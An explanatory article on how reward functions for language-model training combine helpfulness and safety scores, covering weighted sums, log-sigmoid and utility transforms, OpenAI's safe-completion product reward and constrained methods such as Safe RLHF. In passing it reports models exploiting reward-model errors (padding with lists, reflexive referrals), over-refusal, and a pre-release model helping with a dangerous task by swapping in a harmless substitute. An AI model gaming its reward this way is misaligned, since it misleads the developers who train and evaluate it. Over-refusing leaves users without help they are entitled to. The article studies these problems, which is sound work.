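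RedNote, a Chinese social platform, combines averaging and multiplication in the reward for its AI search. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rejected a plain weighted sum because a model could earn easy points for features such as length while neglecting the facts. They separate requirements, such as factual grounding and correct format, from softer goals, such as richness and conciseness. The reward is the geometric mean of the requirement scores, slightly smoothed to keep training stable when scores are near zero, multiplied by a weighted average of the softer scores. The developer can still trade the softer goals against each other, but failing a requirement lowers the whole reward. In a live test, users repeated their searches 2.81% less often than with the previous system. The new system also differed in other ways, so it is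 unknown how much the formula contributed to that improvement.

### Requiring every score to be good

A developer may want answers that are good on every dimension without judging each answer only by its lowest score. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula from that goal.

They start from a known result about training with a drift penalty. If the penalty's weight λ is 1, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

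original probability × e^reward

Suppose the developer wants the model to keep writing the answers it would have written anyway, but only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability should then be proportional to

original probability × P(good)

The two expressions match if e^reward equals P(good), so the reward should be the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good.

The next step is to define "good". Wang, Nagpal and colleagues choose a reference answer for each prompt and call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that from the gap between their scores. Its S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid, so the method is known as a log-sigmoid transformation. With several dimensions, the developer wants the probability that the answer is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, this is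 the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

reward = log P(good coherence) + log P(good usefulness) + log P(good safety)

If we treat the burglary scores as these probabilities, B's reward is log 0.9 + log 0.6 + log 0.9 = −0.72. A comes second with −1.82, of which −1.61 comes from safety. The refusal comes last, since its score of 0.1 alone adds log 0.1 = −2.30.

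The independence assumption may fail. If raters who find an answer useful are also more likely to call it safe, perhaps because of a halo effect, the chance that it is good on both is higher than the product of the two separate chances. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being good on each dimension, the formula gives a 36% chance that it is good on both. The real chance could be as high as 60% if the same raters always approve of both.

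The transformation can also change which answer gets the higher reward. In the paper's example, one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two dimensions. Another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their original Bradley-Terry scores have the same sum, so adding them rates the answers as equally good. After the transformation, the sum reflects the chance that an answer is good on both dimensions. That chance is 81% for the balanced answer and 45% for the other, so training favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8.

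The transformation also shrinks the differences between very high scores. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Few people would notice the difference, but training on the original scores raises the second answer's probability relative to the first by a factor of ten. With transformed scores, the factor is only 1.01. Llama 2's logit conversion instead stretches the differences between very high scores.

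Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both dimensions. The transformed sum won more often no matter how far the trained model had drifted from the original. The gap was largest when the model had drifted far, because the weighted sum's results got worse as the model learned to exploit errors in the reward models.

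The transformed sum also did better when the researchers drew up to 191 answers from the original model and picked the one with the highest reward. The model was not trained further, so it had little chance to exploit such errors, and most of this gain probably came from favouring balanced answers. However, the test favoured this method because an answer had to be good on both dimensions to win. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

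The evidence that the transformation reduces exploitation was clearer when models were trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone. With the original scores, models trained for helpfulness increasingly wrote lists, and models trained for harmlessness kept telling people to consult a doctor, psychologist or lawyer. Both patterns were much less common with the transformed scores.

When the researchers applied the log-sigmoid function without a reference for each prompt, the model did worse than with the original scores. The reference marks what counts as good enough, and the developer uses it, rather than weights, to set how much each value matters. If the developer lowers the reference for safety, more answers count as safe enough, and training concentrates on helpfulness. In the reinforcement learning test, the researchers set the helpfulness reference at roughly the 75th percentile of the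 original model's answers, because the best plain sum had given helpfulness 60% of the weight.

### Making low scores hurt more

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) transforms scores so that an improvement counts for more when the score is low. The idea comes from economics, where a loaf of bread is worth much more to a starving person than to someone with a full pantry.

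The developer chooses a threshold τ and a penalty factor β. A score r becomes

- β × (r − τ) if it is at or below the threshold
- log(r − τ + 1) if it is above the threshold

A third setting, γ, controls how quickly the curve flattens above the threshold. Setting γ = 1 gives the logarithm, and γ = 0 gives a straight line.

Suppose we transform only the safety scores in the burglary example, with a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty factor of 2. A's safety score of 0.2 becomes 2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.6, and the refusal's score of 1.0 becomes log 1.5, or 0.41. Adding the unchanged coherence and usefulness scores gives the refusal 1.41 and A 1.20. The two tied under the plain average, but the refusal now ranks above A. B is still well ahead of both with 1.84.

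Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with a transformed harmlessness score and an unchanged helpfulness score. An AI grader compared its answers with those of a model trained on a plain sum of the scores. On harmlessness, the new model won about 34% of all comparisons, lost about 11% and tied the rest, so it won 75% of those that weren't ties. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

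Other results in the paper make it doubtful that the shape of the curve caused this gain. The researchers also tried many ways of transforming the helpfulness score. One of these (β = 1, γ = 0, τ = −3) is a straight line that adds 3 to every score, which doesn't change which answers are better. Yet the model trained with it also won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness ones. Random differences between training runs, or the way the algorithm adjusts to a different average reward, could therefore explain the main result.

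The results also changed erratically with the settings. When the researchers transformed helpfulness with β = 2 and γ = 1, the win rate on helpfulness was 49% with a threshold of −5, 15% with −3, and 59% with 0. A developer would have to test each threshold to know what trade-off it produces. The researchers acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings and that they tested it only on small models.

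### Can one exchange rate suit every request?

Some critics object to combining the scores at all. They argue that usefulness and safety are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both, so it makes no sense to ask how many points of usefulness are worth one point of safety. People can still compare whole answers. Almost everyone would agree that an assistant should refuse to explain how to build a bomb, even if they couldn't say how much usefulness a point of safety is worth. The critics would therefore ask raters which answer is better for some wider purpose, such as benefiting humanity, and train on those choices.

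This avoids an arbitrary formula, but it brings back the overall rating and its hidden trade-off, because a reward model trained on the raters' choices would still learn how much of one value to give up for another.

A more practical objection is that the right exchange rate depends on the request. Suppose four answers to a question about nerve agents got the same scores as the burglary answers. A developer might want the refusal to win, which requires safety to count more than five times as much as usefulness. Those weights would also make the refusal win on the burglary question, where the overview is better. Raters can partly solve this by giving the nerve agent overview a much lower safety score, but then that score has to represent both how serious the harm would be and how likely the answer is to cause it.

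In *PRAGMA-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead vary the weights with the request. Their method is for models that handle images, where a picture can make a harmless-looking question dangerous. GPT-4o scored each answer from −2 to 2 on helpfulness and harmlessness and picked one of five pairs of weights. A request where only helpfulness matters gets a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a neutral request gets 0.5 for each.

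GPT-4o repeated each rating five times. The researchers then shifted weight towards the dimension on which its scores agreed more. They made the size of the shift partly random to stop the reward model from learning just a few fixed pairs. The reward model learned to predict both scores and their weighted combination, and reinforcement learning used the combination as the reward.

On one test, the resulting version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat the original model in 62.7% of comparisons on helpfulness and 67.9% on harmlessness. The researchers' own version of *Safe RLHF-V* had win rates of 46.9% and 57.7%. On a set of attacks, 31.7% succeeded against the resulting model, compared with 48.8% against the original.

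These results don't show that varying the weights caused the improvement. Wen and colleagues also trained the model to recognize dangerous images, and in their main experiments they removed whole stages of training but didn't compare variable weights with fixed ones. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the trained model may have done well partly by learning GPT-4o's preferences.

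Variable weights also change who sets the trade-off. With a fixed sum, the developer chooses one set of weights, which outsiders can inspect. With variable weights, the developer writes instructions and an AI grader chooses the weights for each request. This resembles Llama 2's tag, except that a mistaken judgement can shift the balance between values without switching one off completely. But it is harder to check than a fixed sum, because the grader makes a separate decision for every request.

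### Giving unreliable ratings less weight

A developer may also want different weights because some ratings are more reliable than others. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination and respecting privacy. Llama 3 70B rated answers from about 70,000 pairs on every rule. For each rule, the researchers measured how often the better rating went to the answer people had preferred.

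Rules with widely scattered ratings were less accurate. Li and colleagues measured the scatter with entropy, which is zero if every rating is the same and highest if all possible ratings are equally common. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on Anthropic's data and −0.96 on data from PKU-SafeRLHF. They therefore made each rule's weight proportional to e^(−entropy/2). For example, a rule with ratings spread evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61. If 90% of a rule's ratings are at one level and 10% are at another, its entropy is 0.33 and it gets about 1.9 times as much weight.

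This raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety comparisons from 85.5% with equal weights to 88.5%. A small neural network that learned to choose the weights for each answer scored 86.0%. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one group of prompts that a model should not answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On safe prompts that sound dangerous, it rose only from 70.4% to 72.4%.

A rule that gave every answer the same rating would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, even though it could never help to choose between answers. The method also measures how well a rule predicts people's preferences rather than how much harm follows when a model breaks it. A rule against helping with weapons might rarely matter in the data and still deserve a high weight. Entropy can help a developer decide how far to trust each rating, but the developer still has to judge how serious each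 kind of harm is.

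## What happened when OpenAI multiplied helpfulness by safety?

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method called safe-completion training. For prompts that raise safety questions, the reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method and compares it with OpenAI's earlier approach.

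### From refusing requests to limiting answers

OpenAI had previously trained its models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it in full or refuse. This works for openly malicious requests but less well for dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, like the question about how burglars choose houses. The model has to guess the user's intent from the wording, so a small change in wording can reverse its decision. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, which OpenAI trained this way, for the same technical details about pyrotechnics in two slightly different ways. It answered one version in full and refused the other in a single line.

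Safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer is safe, so the assistant doesn't have to work out whether someone asking about burglars is a homeowner. A general overview is acceptable either way.

OpenAI also rewrote its content policy on wrongdoing. The old policy required the model to refuse any request for advice on wrongdoing, or any request that looked too much like one. The new policy is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. It allows a broad overview of common car theft methods, for example, but not specific instructions. A user's stated intent still matters. The model should refuse someone who announces a plan to hurt people, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

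### Two stages of training

In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI trains the assistant to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

OpenAI had used the same procedure for o3, but with instructions to either comply or refuse. Under the safe-completion instructions, the model can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse with a short reason and constructive alternatives.

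The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two reward models each score the final answer from 0 to 1. An answer that fully follows the policy gets 1 for safety, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. The helpfulness score is high if the answer does what the user asked, which Yuan and colleagues call direct helpfulness. It is also high if the answer supports the user's wellbeing and underlying goals in another way, such as by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer. They call this indirect helpfulness. The reward is

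reward = helpfulness × safety

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards had instead added safety terms to a helpfulness score.

### How the product ranks the four answers

| Answer | Usefulness | Safety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: detailed and operational | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| B: a general overview | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| C: a flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| D: a rambling overview | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

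B scores highest. D comes a close second because the formula has no coherence score, so D's muddled prose lowers its score only by making it slightly less useful.

In a weighted sum, an extra 0.1 of usefulness raises every answer's reward by the same amount. In a product, the increase depends on how safe the answer is, so the same improvement would add 0.09 to B's reward but only 0.02 to A's. An extra 0.1 of safety would add 0.09 to A's reward. The formula therefore rewards making a dangerous answer safer much more than making it more useful, and the reverse is true of a refusal.

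Taking logarithms turns the product into the log-sigmoid sum from the previous section, without its coherence term. The four answers get −1.71, −0.62, −2.30 and −0.80, which is the same ranking as before. But OpenAI trains on the product itself, which changes much less than its logarithm when a score is already low. If A's safety fell from 0.2 to 0.02, its product would fall by only 0.16, while the logarithm would fall by 2.30. The product also can't go below zero, so a disastrous answer never scores much worse than a useless one.

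Ordinary weights don't affect the ranking, because doubling every helpfulness score doubles every reward. A developer who wanted safety to count for more could raise the safety score to a power. Squaring it would cut A's reward to 0.04, below the refusal's 0.10, and B would still rank first with 0.49. OpenAI's formula has no such exponent, so the trade-off between helpfulness and safety depends on how the two reward models assign their scores.

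### Why refusals need credit for being helpful

With the original scores, the dangerous answer still scores higher than the flat refusal, 0.18 to 0.10. The refusal ranks higher only if the dangerous answer's safety score is below about 0.11 (0.10 divided by 0.9).

OpenAI's scale reduces this problem, because a definite violation should score zero and earn no reward, but reward models make mistakes. Suppose the safety model gives A a zero 85% of the time, but misses the violation and gives it a 1 the other 15%. A then earns 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 on average, which is more than the refusal earns. In this example, training would favour A over a flat refusal whenever the safety model missed more than about 11% of violations.

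Suppose raters also credit indirect helpfulness, so that a refusal scores 0.5 for helpfulness instead of 0.1 if it explains why the assistant won't describe burglars' methods in detail and offers advice on locks and lighting. Its reward is then 0.50. To beat it, A would need a safety score above 0.56, or the safety model would have to miss more than 56% of violations. The flat refusal still earns only 0.10, so the reward strongly favors the more useful refusal.

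But if the refusal got more than 0.54 for helpfulness, it would beat B, and the assistant would learn to withhold an overview that the policy allows. The helpfulness model has to score a good refusal well above a flat one, but below a safe answer to the question.

*SafeSearch* (2025), a project on AI search agents, solves the first problem more directly. It gives every unsafe answer a negative score and scores safe answers by their helpfulness, so even a flat refusal scores higher than an unsafe answer. But it labels each answer only as safe or unsafe, so this score can't reward the model for making a violation less serious.

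Multiplying the ratings can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If every answer it writes to a prompt gets zero for safety, every reward is zero, and training can't favour one answer over another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes this risk for a reward that gave credit for good behaviour only when the model's answer was correct. That design stopped the model from earning more reward while its answers got worse, but the model would have learned nothing if nearly every answer had been wrong. The guide recommends training on examples first or giving partial credit. OpenAI's method does both, since its first stage teaches the model to write safe answers, and an answer with minor violations still earns some reward.

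### The tests against refusal training

OpenAI ran two comparisons. In the controlled one, it trained two models resembling its o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and kept the architecture and the rest of the training the same. The other compared two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so this comparison is more realistic but harder to interpret.

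The largest test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. An AI grader decided whether each answer was safe under OpenAI's policy, and each answer then received a helpfulness rating from 1 to 4. Yuan and colleagues averaged the helpfulness ratings of the safe answers only.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, although it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on malicious ones. Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3. A model that learns to explain its refusals will therefore score higher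 even if it gives no more of the help the user requested. In the production pair, safety rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

OpenAI then hired people to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as safe, and chose the more helpful answer or called a tie.

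| Pair | Training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Production | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Production | Safe completion (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

Excluding ties, safe completions won about 64% of the helpfulness comparisons in both pairs. The share of answers rated unsafe fell from 13% to 10% in the controlled pair and from 15% to 10% in the production pair. The share with the worst rating, 0, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair.

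The reviewers did not see OpenAI's content policy. This makes their ratings a useful check, because a model could satisfy OpenAI's AI grader by learning the quirks of the policy. But it also left the reviewers without a common standard. OpenAI chose reviewers with a good record on knowledge work, and these reviewers may not have recognized every technical detail that makes an answer dangerous.

The reviewers also picked the answer that best balanced helpfulness against avoiding harm, and they were much more likely to choose safe completions. OpenAI thus used an overall rating to check the trade-off its formula produced.

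A separate test covered 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones that sounded risky. An AI grader judged how much harm each unsafe answer could do. For o3, 42.7% of the unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the number carrying a moderate or high risk fell proportionally more than the percentage did. But in the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe on these prompts, and the benefit was about half a point more helpfulness. Some of GPT-5's safety advantage over o3 may therefore come from its other improvements.

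### Was the multiplication responsible?

The controlled comparison is good evidence that safe-completion training works better than refusal training, but not that multiplying the scores works better than combining them another way. OpenAI changed the examples in the first stage, replaced a reward for refusing correctly with a graded safety score, started rewarding indirect helpfulness, and multiplied the two scores. Any of these changes could have produced some of the gains.

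The drop in severity, for example, may come from the graded safety score. Giving a minor violation a higher reward than a serious one encourages milder mistakes, and it would do so even if OpenAI added the scores instead of multiplying them.

The more helpful refusals may come largely from the examples. *PsychoSafe* (2026) combined a carefully designed prompt with fine-tuning on 8,019 sample refusals that acknowledge the user's feelings and suggest something constructive. This raised the quality of refusals by up to 28% without reducing the models' other abilities. Examples can probably produce much of the improvement in refusals before reinforcement learning starts.

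*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares the formulas themselves, using quality and length instead of helpfulness and safety. Multiplying the two scores made answers shorter while keeping their quality as high as in ordinary training. Adding a length score only when quality passed a threshold worked less well and made answers too short. This supports multiplication, but a program can measure length exactly, while safety scores contain errors that multiplication passes into the reward, as in the example of the missed violations.

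Yuan and colleagues do not report a direct test of multiplication against other ways of combining the ratings. Such a test would train one assistant on the product and others on a weighted sum or a threshold rule, using the same examples and the same two reward models for all of them.

### Later models and outside tests

OpenAI still organizes its safety testing around safe completions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate" as the main measure on difficult prompts. This rate measures only whether the model's answer and actions break the policy, so a flat refusal would pass. OpenAI therefore also measures over-refusal, and reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones. The October 2026 documents for later models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),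 also have sections on safe completions. However, the name of a test doesn't show what reward was used in training, and OpenAI may have changed the formula since GPT-5.

OpenAI has also started to vary the trade-off from user to user. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people flagged as potentially high risk and to apply stricter limits for users under 18.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested how well the approach works in practice, using 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same but the user's intent is benign, ambiguous or malicious. The researchers scored each answer by multiplying helpfulness by safety, much as OpenAI did in its safe-completion training, except that safety could only be 0 or 1. GPT-5.4 came first of 20 models with an average of 0.56, compared with 0.42 across all the models. A perfect score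 isn't realistic, because malicious prompts leave little room for safe help. The comparison may favour GPT-5.4, since the researchers used it to generate the prompts and their scoring formula is close to OpenAI's.

Their most important finding is that high-level answers to dual-use prompts, like B, were unsafe 58% of the time across the 20 models, slightly more often than direct answers (52%). Even without the steps, a general answer could reveal a weak point or a useful strategy. When a model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that, only 19% of its answers were unsafe. In the burglary example, this would mean explaining how to secure a house instead of summarizing how burglars choose one.

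These rates depend on an AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On dual-use prompts, Uppaal and colleagues found that its harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 between people. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 58% and 19% is large.

The same study suggests that wording still matters. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model five versions of every dual-use prompt. On average, a model answered all five versions safely for only 53% of the prompts. GPT-5.4's scores also varied between versions, mainly because some of its answers were safe and others weren't. When the researchers showed it prompts that it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of answer was appropriate, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it didn't always apply the policy it had learned.

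Results on images look much worse but are harder to interpret. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models by asking them to describe pictures containing harmful written requests. A response counted as a safe completion if it described the picture and warned about the text. GPT-5 did both 2.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 0.2%, while the best model, GPT-5-Nano, reached 12.9%. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the time and GPT-5 only 3%, so GPT-5 failed mostly by leaving out the warning. This is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 would help somebody do harm, because describing a picture of a dangerous question is much less harmful than answering the question.

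A biosecurity test from October and November 2026 raises a more serious concern about redirection. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's separate biological safety filters switched off. The model rarely refused one set of high-risk requests. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and then helped with the rest of the task. SecureBio warned that a user could still apply that help to the dangerous version. A reward model that didn't account for this might score the response highly on both helpfulness and safety, because the answer was useful and the substitute was harmless. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, even with the filters off.

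## Can safety be a limit to meet instead of a score to trade?

With a weighted sum or a product, extra usefulness can make up for lower safety. A developer can instead set a minimum level of safety and train the model to be as useful as possible without falling below it.

Suppose the developer requires the model's answers to the burglary question to average at least 0.8 for safety. Always giving A, the detailed answer, would break the limit with an average of 0.2. Always giving B, the general overview, would score 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to spare. Each time the model gives A instead of B, it loses 0.7 of safety, so it can afford to give A one time in seven:

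average safety = (6/7 × 0.9) + (1/7 × 0.2) = 0.8

average usefulness = (6/7 × 0.6) + (1/7 × 0.9) = 0.643

No other mixture that meets the limit is as useful. Mixing A with C, the flat refusal, would give an average usefulness of only 0.3.

The best model under this limit therefore gives the dangerous answer to one user in seven. If the limit applied to every answer instead of the average, the model would always give B, and usefulness would fall only slightly, to 0.6.

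### Finding the price of safety

The standard way to turn the limit into a reward is to put a price on safety, called the multiplier:

reward = usefulness + multiplier × (safety − 0.8)

A's reward is 0.9 − (0.6 × multiplier) and B's is 0.6 + (0.1 × multiplier). They tie when the multiplier is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. B has the higher reward when the multiplier is above that, but when it is below, A does, and training pushes the model to give A every time.

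The developer doesn't have to work out this multiplier in advance. Training starts with a guess, raises the multiplier when average safety is below the limit, and lowers it when average safety is above. Suppose each adjustment is a tenth of the gap. While the model gives A, safety is 0.6 too low and the multiplier rises by 0.06 per step. Once the multiplier passes 0.43 and the model switches to B, safety is 0.1 too high and the multiplier falls by 0.01 per step. Six steps with B undo one step with A, so over time training produces the mixture of six parts B to one part A.

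At any moment, though, this model gives only A or only B, so the result depends on when training stops. A drift penalty helps by keeping the model from switching completely to one answer. The earlier formula for the ideal model, original probability × e^reward, assumed a penalty weight of 1. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general version, which divides the reward by the weight. If the weight is 0.1 and the model originally gave only A and B, equally often, a multiplier of about 0.68 makes B six times as likely as A. The model can then keep to that mixture while the multiplier stays fixed.

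Once the multiplier settles, the reward ranks answers exactly as a weighted sum would, with a weight learned during training to meet the limit the developer chose.

The multiplier also shows how much a stricter limit would reduce usefulness. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers usefulness from 0.643 to 0.6, a loss of 0.43 points per point of safety. Raising it again to 0.95 forces the model to refuse half the time, and usefulness drops to 0.35, a loss of 5 points per point of safety. If the multiplier rises sharply during training, the limit may be causing refusals, or the model may be unable to meet it at all.

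### How Safe RLHF sets the limit

*Safe RLHF*, a 2023 method from Peking University, brought this approach to language models. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, where a higher score means a more harmful answer.

The harmful and harmless labels mentioned earlier give the cost scale a meaningful zero. Crowdworkers chose each label after checking 14 categories, including violence, privacy violations and self-harm. The researchers imagined an answer exactly on the boundary and gave it a cost of zero. A harmful label then counts as a comparison in which the answer was more harmful than the imaginary one, and a harmless label counts as the reverse. The Bradley-Terry formula turns any cost into a probability:

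P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cost))

An answer with a cost of 2 has an 88% chance of being harmful, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance. The comparisons matter as well as the labels, since harmlessness improved much less when the researchers used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost.

They wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or below. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for everything a model might write, so they put the limit on the average cost instead. The reward is

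reward = (helpfulness score − multiplier × cost) / (1 + multiplier)

The division stops the reward from growing just because the multiplier has. Training alternates between updating the assistant and updating the multiplier, using a running average of recent costs:

log(new multiplier) = log(old multiplier) + rate × old multiplier × (average cost − limit)

In the last round of training, the multiplier started at 1, the rate was 0.04 and the limit was −3. An average cost of −1, two points over the limit, would raise the multiplier to 1.08. An average cost of −5 would lower it to 0.92.

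### Results over three rounds

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that could follow instructions but often gave harmful answers. In each round they collected new ratings, trained new reward and cost models, and used them to train the assistant. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest version and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

The share of answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The assistant also became more helpful. In human comparisons, it gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

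The limit can't account for all of this improvement. Alpaca had a lot of room to improve, and each round added new data and more training. The researchers also changed the limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the other two.

A more direct test compared the method with the seven fixed weights mentioned earlier. GPT-4 judged how often each resulting assistant beat Alpaca. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one value but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still balanced the two values less well than *Safe RLHF*.

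This is a little surprising, since a multiplier that has settled is itself a fixed weight. Perhaps the best weight lay between two of those tested, or perhaps it helps to change the weight during training, emphasizing harm more while the assistant is still dangerous. Training another assistant with the multiplier's final value as a fixed weight would help distinguish these explanations. GPT-4 was the only judge in this comparison, although its judgments of the three rounds broadly matched people's.

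An adjustable multiplier gives training another way to fail. When Ji and colleagues applied the method to images in *Safe RLHF-V*, safety improved by 34.2% and helpfulness by 34.3%. But they found training highly unstable and added a further bound to stabilize it. When progress stalled, they often couldn't tell whether the data, the settings or the method itself was the cause.

### Choosing a level instead of an exchange rate

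Many people have opinions about how often an assistant may give dangerous advice, but hardly anyone has a view on how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in safety. A limit such as "at most one harmful answer in a thousand" makes sense to regulators and the public, and people can check it by labelling a sample of answers. The limit also keeps its meaning if the developer switches to a helpfulness model with a different scale, whereas a weight would need adjusting.

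The limit in *Safe RLHF* is harder to interpret because average cost doesn't measure the share of harmful answers. One answer's low cost can offset another's high cost, which Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer has a 99% chance of being harmful by the formula above, so about half the answers are harmful. Averaging the probabilities of harm instead of the costs would give about 50% and reveal the problem.

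Any average also depends on which prompts it covers. If the developer adds thousands of recipe requests, the very safe answers to them leave more room for dangerous answers elsewhere. A limit therefore needs to specify a set of prompts as well as a number.

Changing the limit normally requires retraining the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

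### Limits on each answer

Peng and colleagues prevent safety compensation, in which safe answers offset harmful ones, by counting a cost only when it is above zero. In their example, the safe answer counts as 0 instead of −10, so the average cost is 2.5, which exceeds the limit. The method then rewards safe answers only for helpfulness. The weight on harm can rise but never fall, so the researchers cap it.

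They tested this on two small models. The table gives the average cost, the share of answers each judge called safe, and the change in the average helpfulness score.

| Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, original | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Limit on the average | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Limit on each answer | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
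| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
| Limit on the average | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Limit on each answer | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The models trained with *Safe RLHF*'s limit on average cost had averages far below zero, but the cost model still classified 9% and 23% of their answers as unsafe, which is an example of safety compensation. The new method did better according to both judges, without losing helpfulness. The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves, while for Alpaca they used the published *Safe RLHF* model. Even when the limit applied to each answer, 4% and 9% of answers exceeded it.

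*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) goes further and gives every training example its own multiplier. The multiplier rises on examples where the model keeps breaking the safety limit and stays low on the others. This partly answers the objection that a single weight on safety can't suit prompts about both burglary and nerve agents, since training finds a separate weight for each prompt.

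In the safety test, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had to give a refusal a high probability on unsafe prompts and a low probability on safe ones. The average violation among the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09 with separate multipliers and 0.31 with a limit on the average. The model with separate multipliers refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its score on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. With other methods, reaching the same refusal rate lowered that score by 9%.

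A stricter average limit may not achieve the same thing. When Hounie and colleagues tightened the average limit on another task, ranking search results, the largest violations remained.

One weakness of separate limits is that a single mislabelled example can keep pushing its multiplier up. The researchers therefore tried letting training loosen individual limits in exchange for a penalty. This lowered the share of answers that a cost model classified as harmless from 96% to 77%, or to 60% when the penalty was smaller. Their experiment defines safety as refusing and trains the model on examples instead of using reinforcement learning. It doesn't show whether separate limits would lead a model to write B, the general overview, when that is the best answer.

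Another option is to limit the worst answers as a group. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's harm scores before and after training, across the range from its safest answers to its most harmful. When the comparison counted only the most harmful answers, 97% of the trained model's answers were safe, compared with 93% for *Safe RLHF*, but they were less helpful. When it counted the whole range equally, 92% were safe, so the benefit seems to come from concentrating on the worst answers.

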